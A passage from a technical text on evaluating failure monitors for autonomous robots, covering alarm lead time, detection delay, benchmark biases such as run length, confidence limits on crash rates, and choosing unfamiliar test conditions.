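Suppose a detector raises an alarm before 80 of 100 crashes at 8 m/s, but only 50 of those alarms come at least 0.9 seconds before the crash. If the robot can only brake, and needs that much warning to stop in time, the useful detection rate is 50 per cent.

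*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) is an early study that reported warning times. Its monitor, SelfOracle, uses reconstruction error. In a driving simulator, it anticipated 77 per cent of crashes and departures from the road, up to 6 seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) later found that monitors based on ensembles and dropout predicted failures better than SelfOracle did. Because SelfOracle's 6 seconds is a maximum, judging a fallback also requires the share of alarms that leave the robot enough time to stop.

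*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) treats detection as finding the moment when a model's prediction errors change, and notes that stricter control of false alarms often delays detection. A test should therefore report the detection rate and the delay at the same threshold.

Whether an alarm is late also depends on the fallback. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restored the simulation to saved points in 66 failed runs of one robot arm and tried again from each point. With a success threshold of 50 per cent, they found a recoverable point in 14 runs if the planner carried on, and in 34 if it could also use a scripted recovery. In more than half of the runs that had both an alarm and a recoverable point when the planner carried on, every monitor raised its alarm after the last such point. But an alarm at a random time would also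 have been late in about 73 per cent of recoverable failures with this type of planner, so lateness alone doesn't show that a monitor is bad.

A failure detector can score well by tracking only elapsed time. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined FIPER, the monitor for imitation-trained robots described earlier. In FIPER's tests, successful runs stop as soon as the robot finishes the task, while failed runs often continue to the time limit, so an alarm that goes off after a fixed number of steps catches mostly failures. Such an alarm matched or beat FIPER on four of the five tasks, and on one of them its balanced accuracy was 97 per cent, compared with FIPER's 71 per cent. When the score rewarded early alarms, the fixed-time alarm was never significantly better than FIPER.

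In navigation the bias may be in the opposite direction, because a crash ends a run early, while a successful run lasts longer and leaves more time for false alarms. Counting false alarms per minute of driving instead of per run would remove much of this bias.

### How many runs are enough?

If the laps are independent, the adjustable filter's 60 clean laps at low grip are consistent with a crash rate of up to about 5 per cent, by the same calculation as for the 25 forest runs (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). For larger tests, the upper limit on the crash rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs. A limit of 0.1 per cent requires 2,995 runs without a crash. A limit of 1 per cent requires 299 runs if there are no crashes and about 473 if there is one.

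Laps on the same track are probably not independent, because the car takes the same corners each time. A standard correction divides the total number of laps by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of laps per track and ρ is the correlation between them. If each of the three tracks had 20 laps and ρ were 0.2, the 60 laps would count as 12.5 independent laps, and the limit would rise to 21 per cent.

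In Zhang and colleagues' tests, repeating trials in the same eight scenes provided little information about other scenes. At a target speed of 5 m/s, their filtered drone succeeded in all 400 trials in those eight scenes. If the trials were independent, the failure rate would be below 0.8 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. But in the 16-scene comparison at the same target speed, the drone failed in 6 of 160 trials, or 3.75 per cent.

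Comparing two planners takes more runs than testing one. Lee gives a formula for the number needed to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. By this formula, each planner needs 356 runs to tell a 60 per cent success rate from a 70 per cent one, and about 435 to tell a 5 per cent crash rate from a 10 per cent one. Flying both planners on identical missions, as Lee did, usually reduces the number.

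### Novelty that the designer did not choose

A designer who picks the unfamiliar conditions for a test may pick ones that the detector can notice. Sharp corners suit a detector that uses lidar scans. A fairer test would vary appearance and danger separately:

| | Harmless | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Looks familiar | An ordinary corridor | Ice on a familiar corner |
| Looks unfamiliar | A repainted corridor | A forest after training in hallways |

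The repainted corridor tests for false alarms and the icy corner for missed alarms. A detector that responds only to appearance will do well in the forest but fail on the ice. Testing only in an ordinary corridor and a forest, much as the 2015 trials did, can't reveal either fault.

Someone other than the designer should choose the test conditions and keep them hidden until the system is final. Lee published a test plan before running any experiments, but revised the filter after seeing its results on 36 of the 180 test missions. The success rate on the other 144 was almost the same as on the full set. This is reassuring, but those missions took place in the same simulated forests.

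The number of conditions also limits what a test can show. If a robot handles ten kinds of unfamiliar condition without a crash, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the share of kinds that would make it crash is still 26 per cent. To bring that limit below 5 per cent, the robot would have to handle 59 kinds without a crash. These figures assume that the testers drew the conditions at random from all those the robot will meet, and nobody has a complete list of those.
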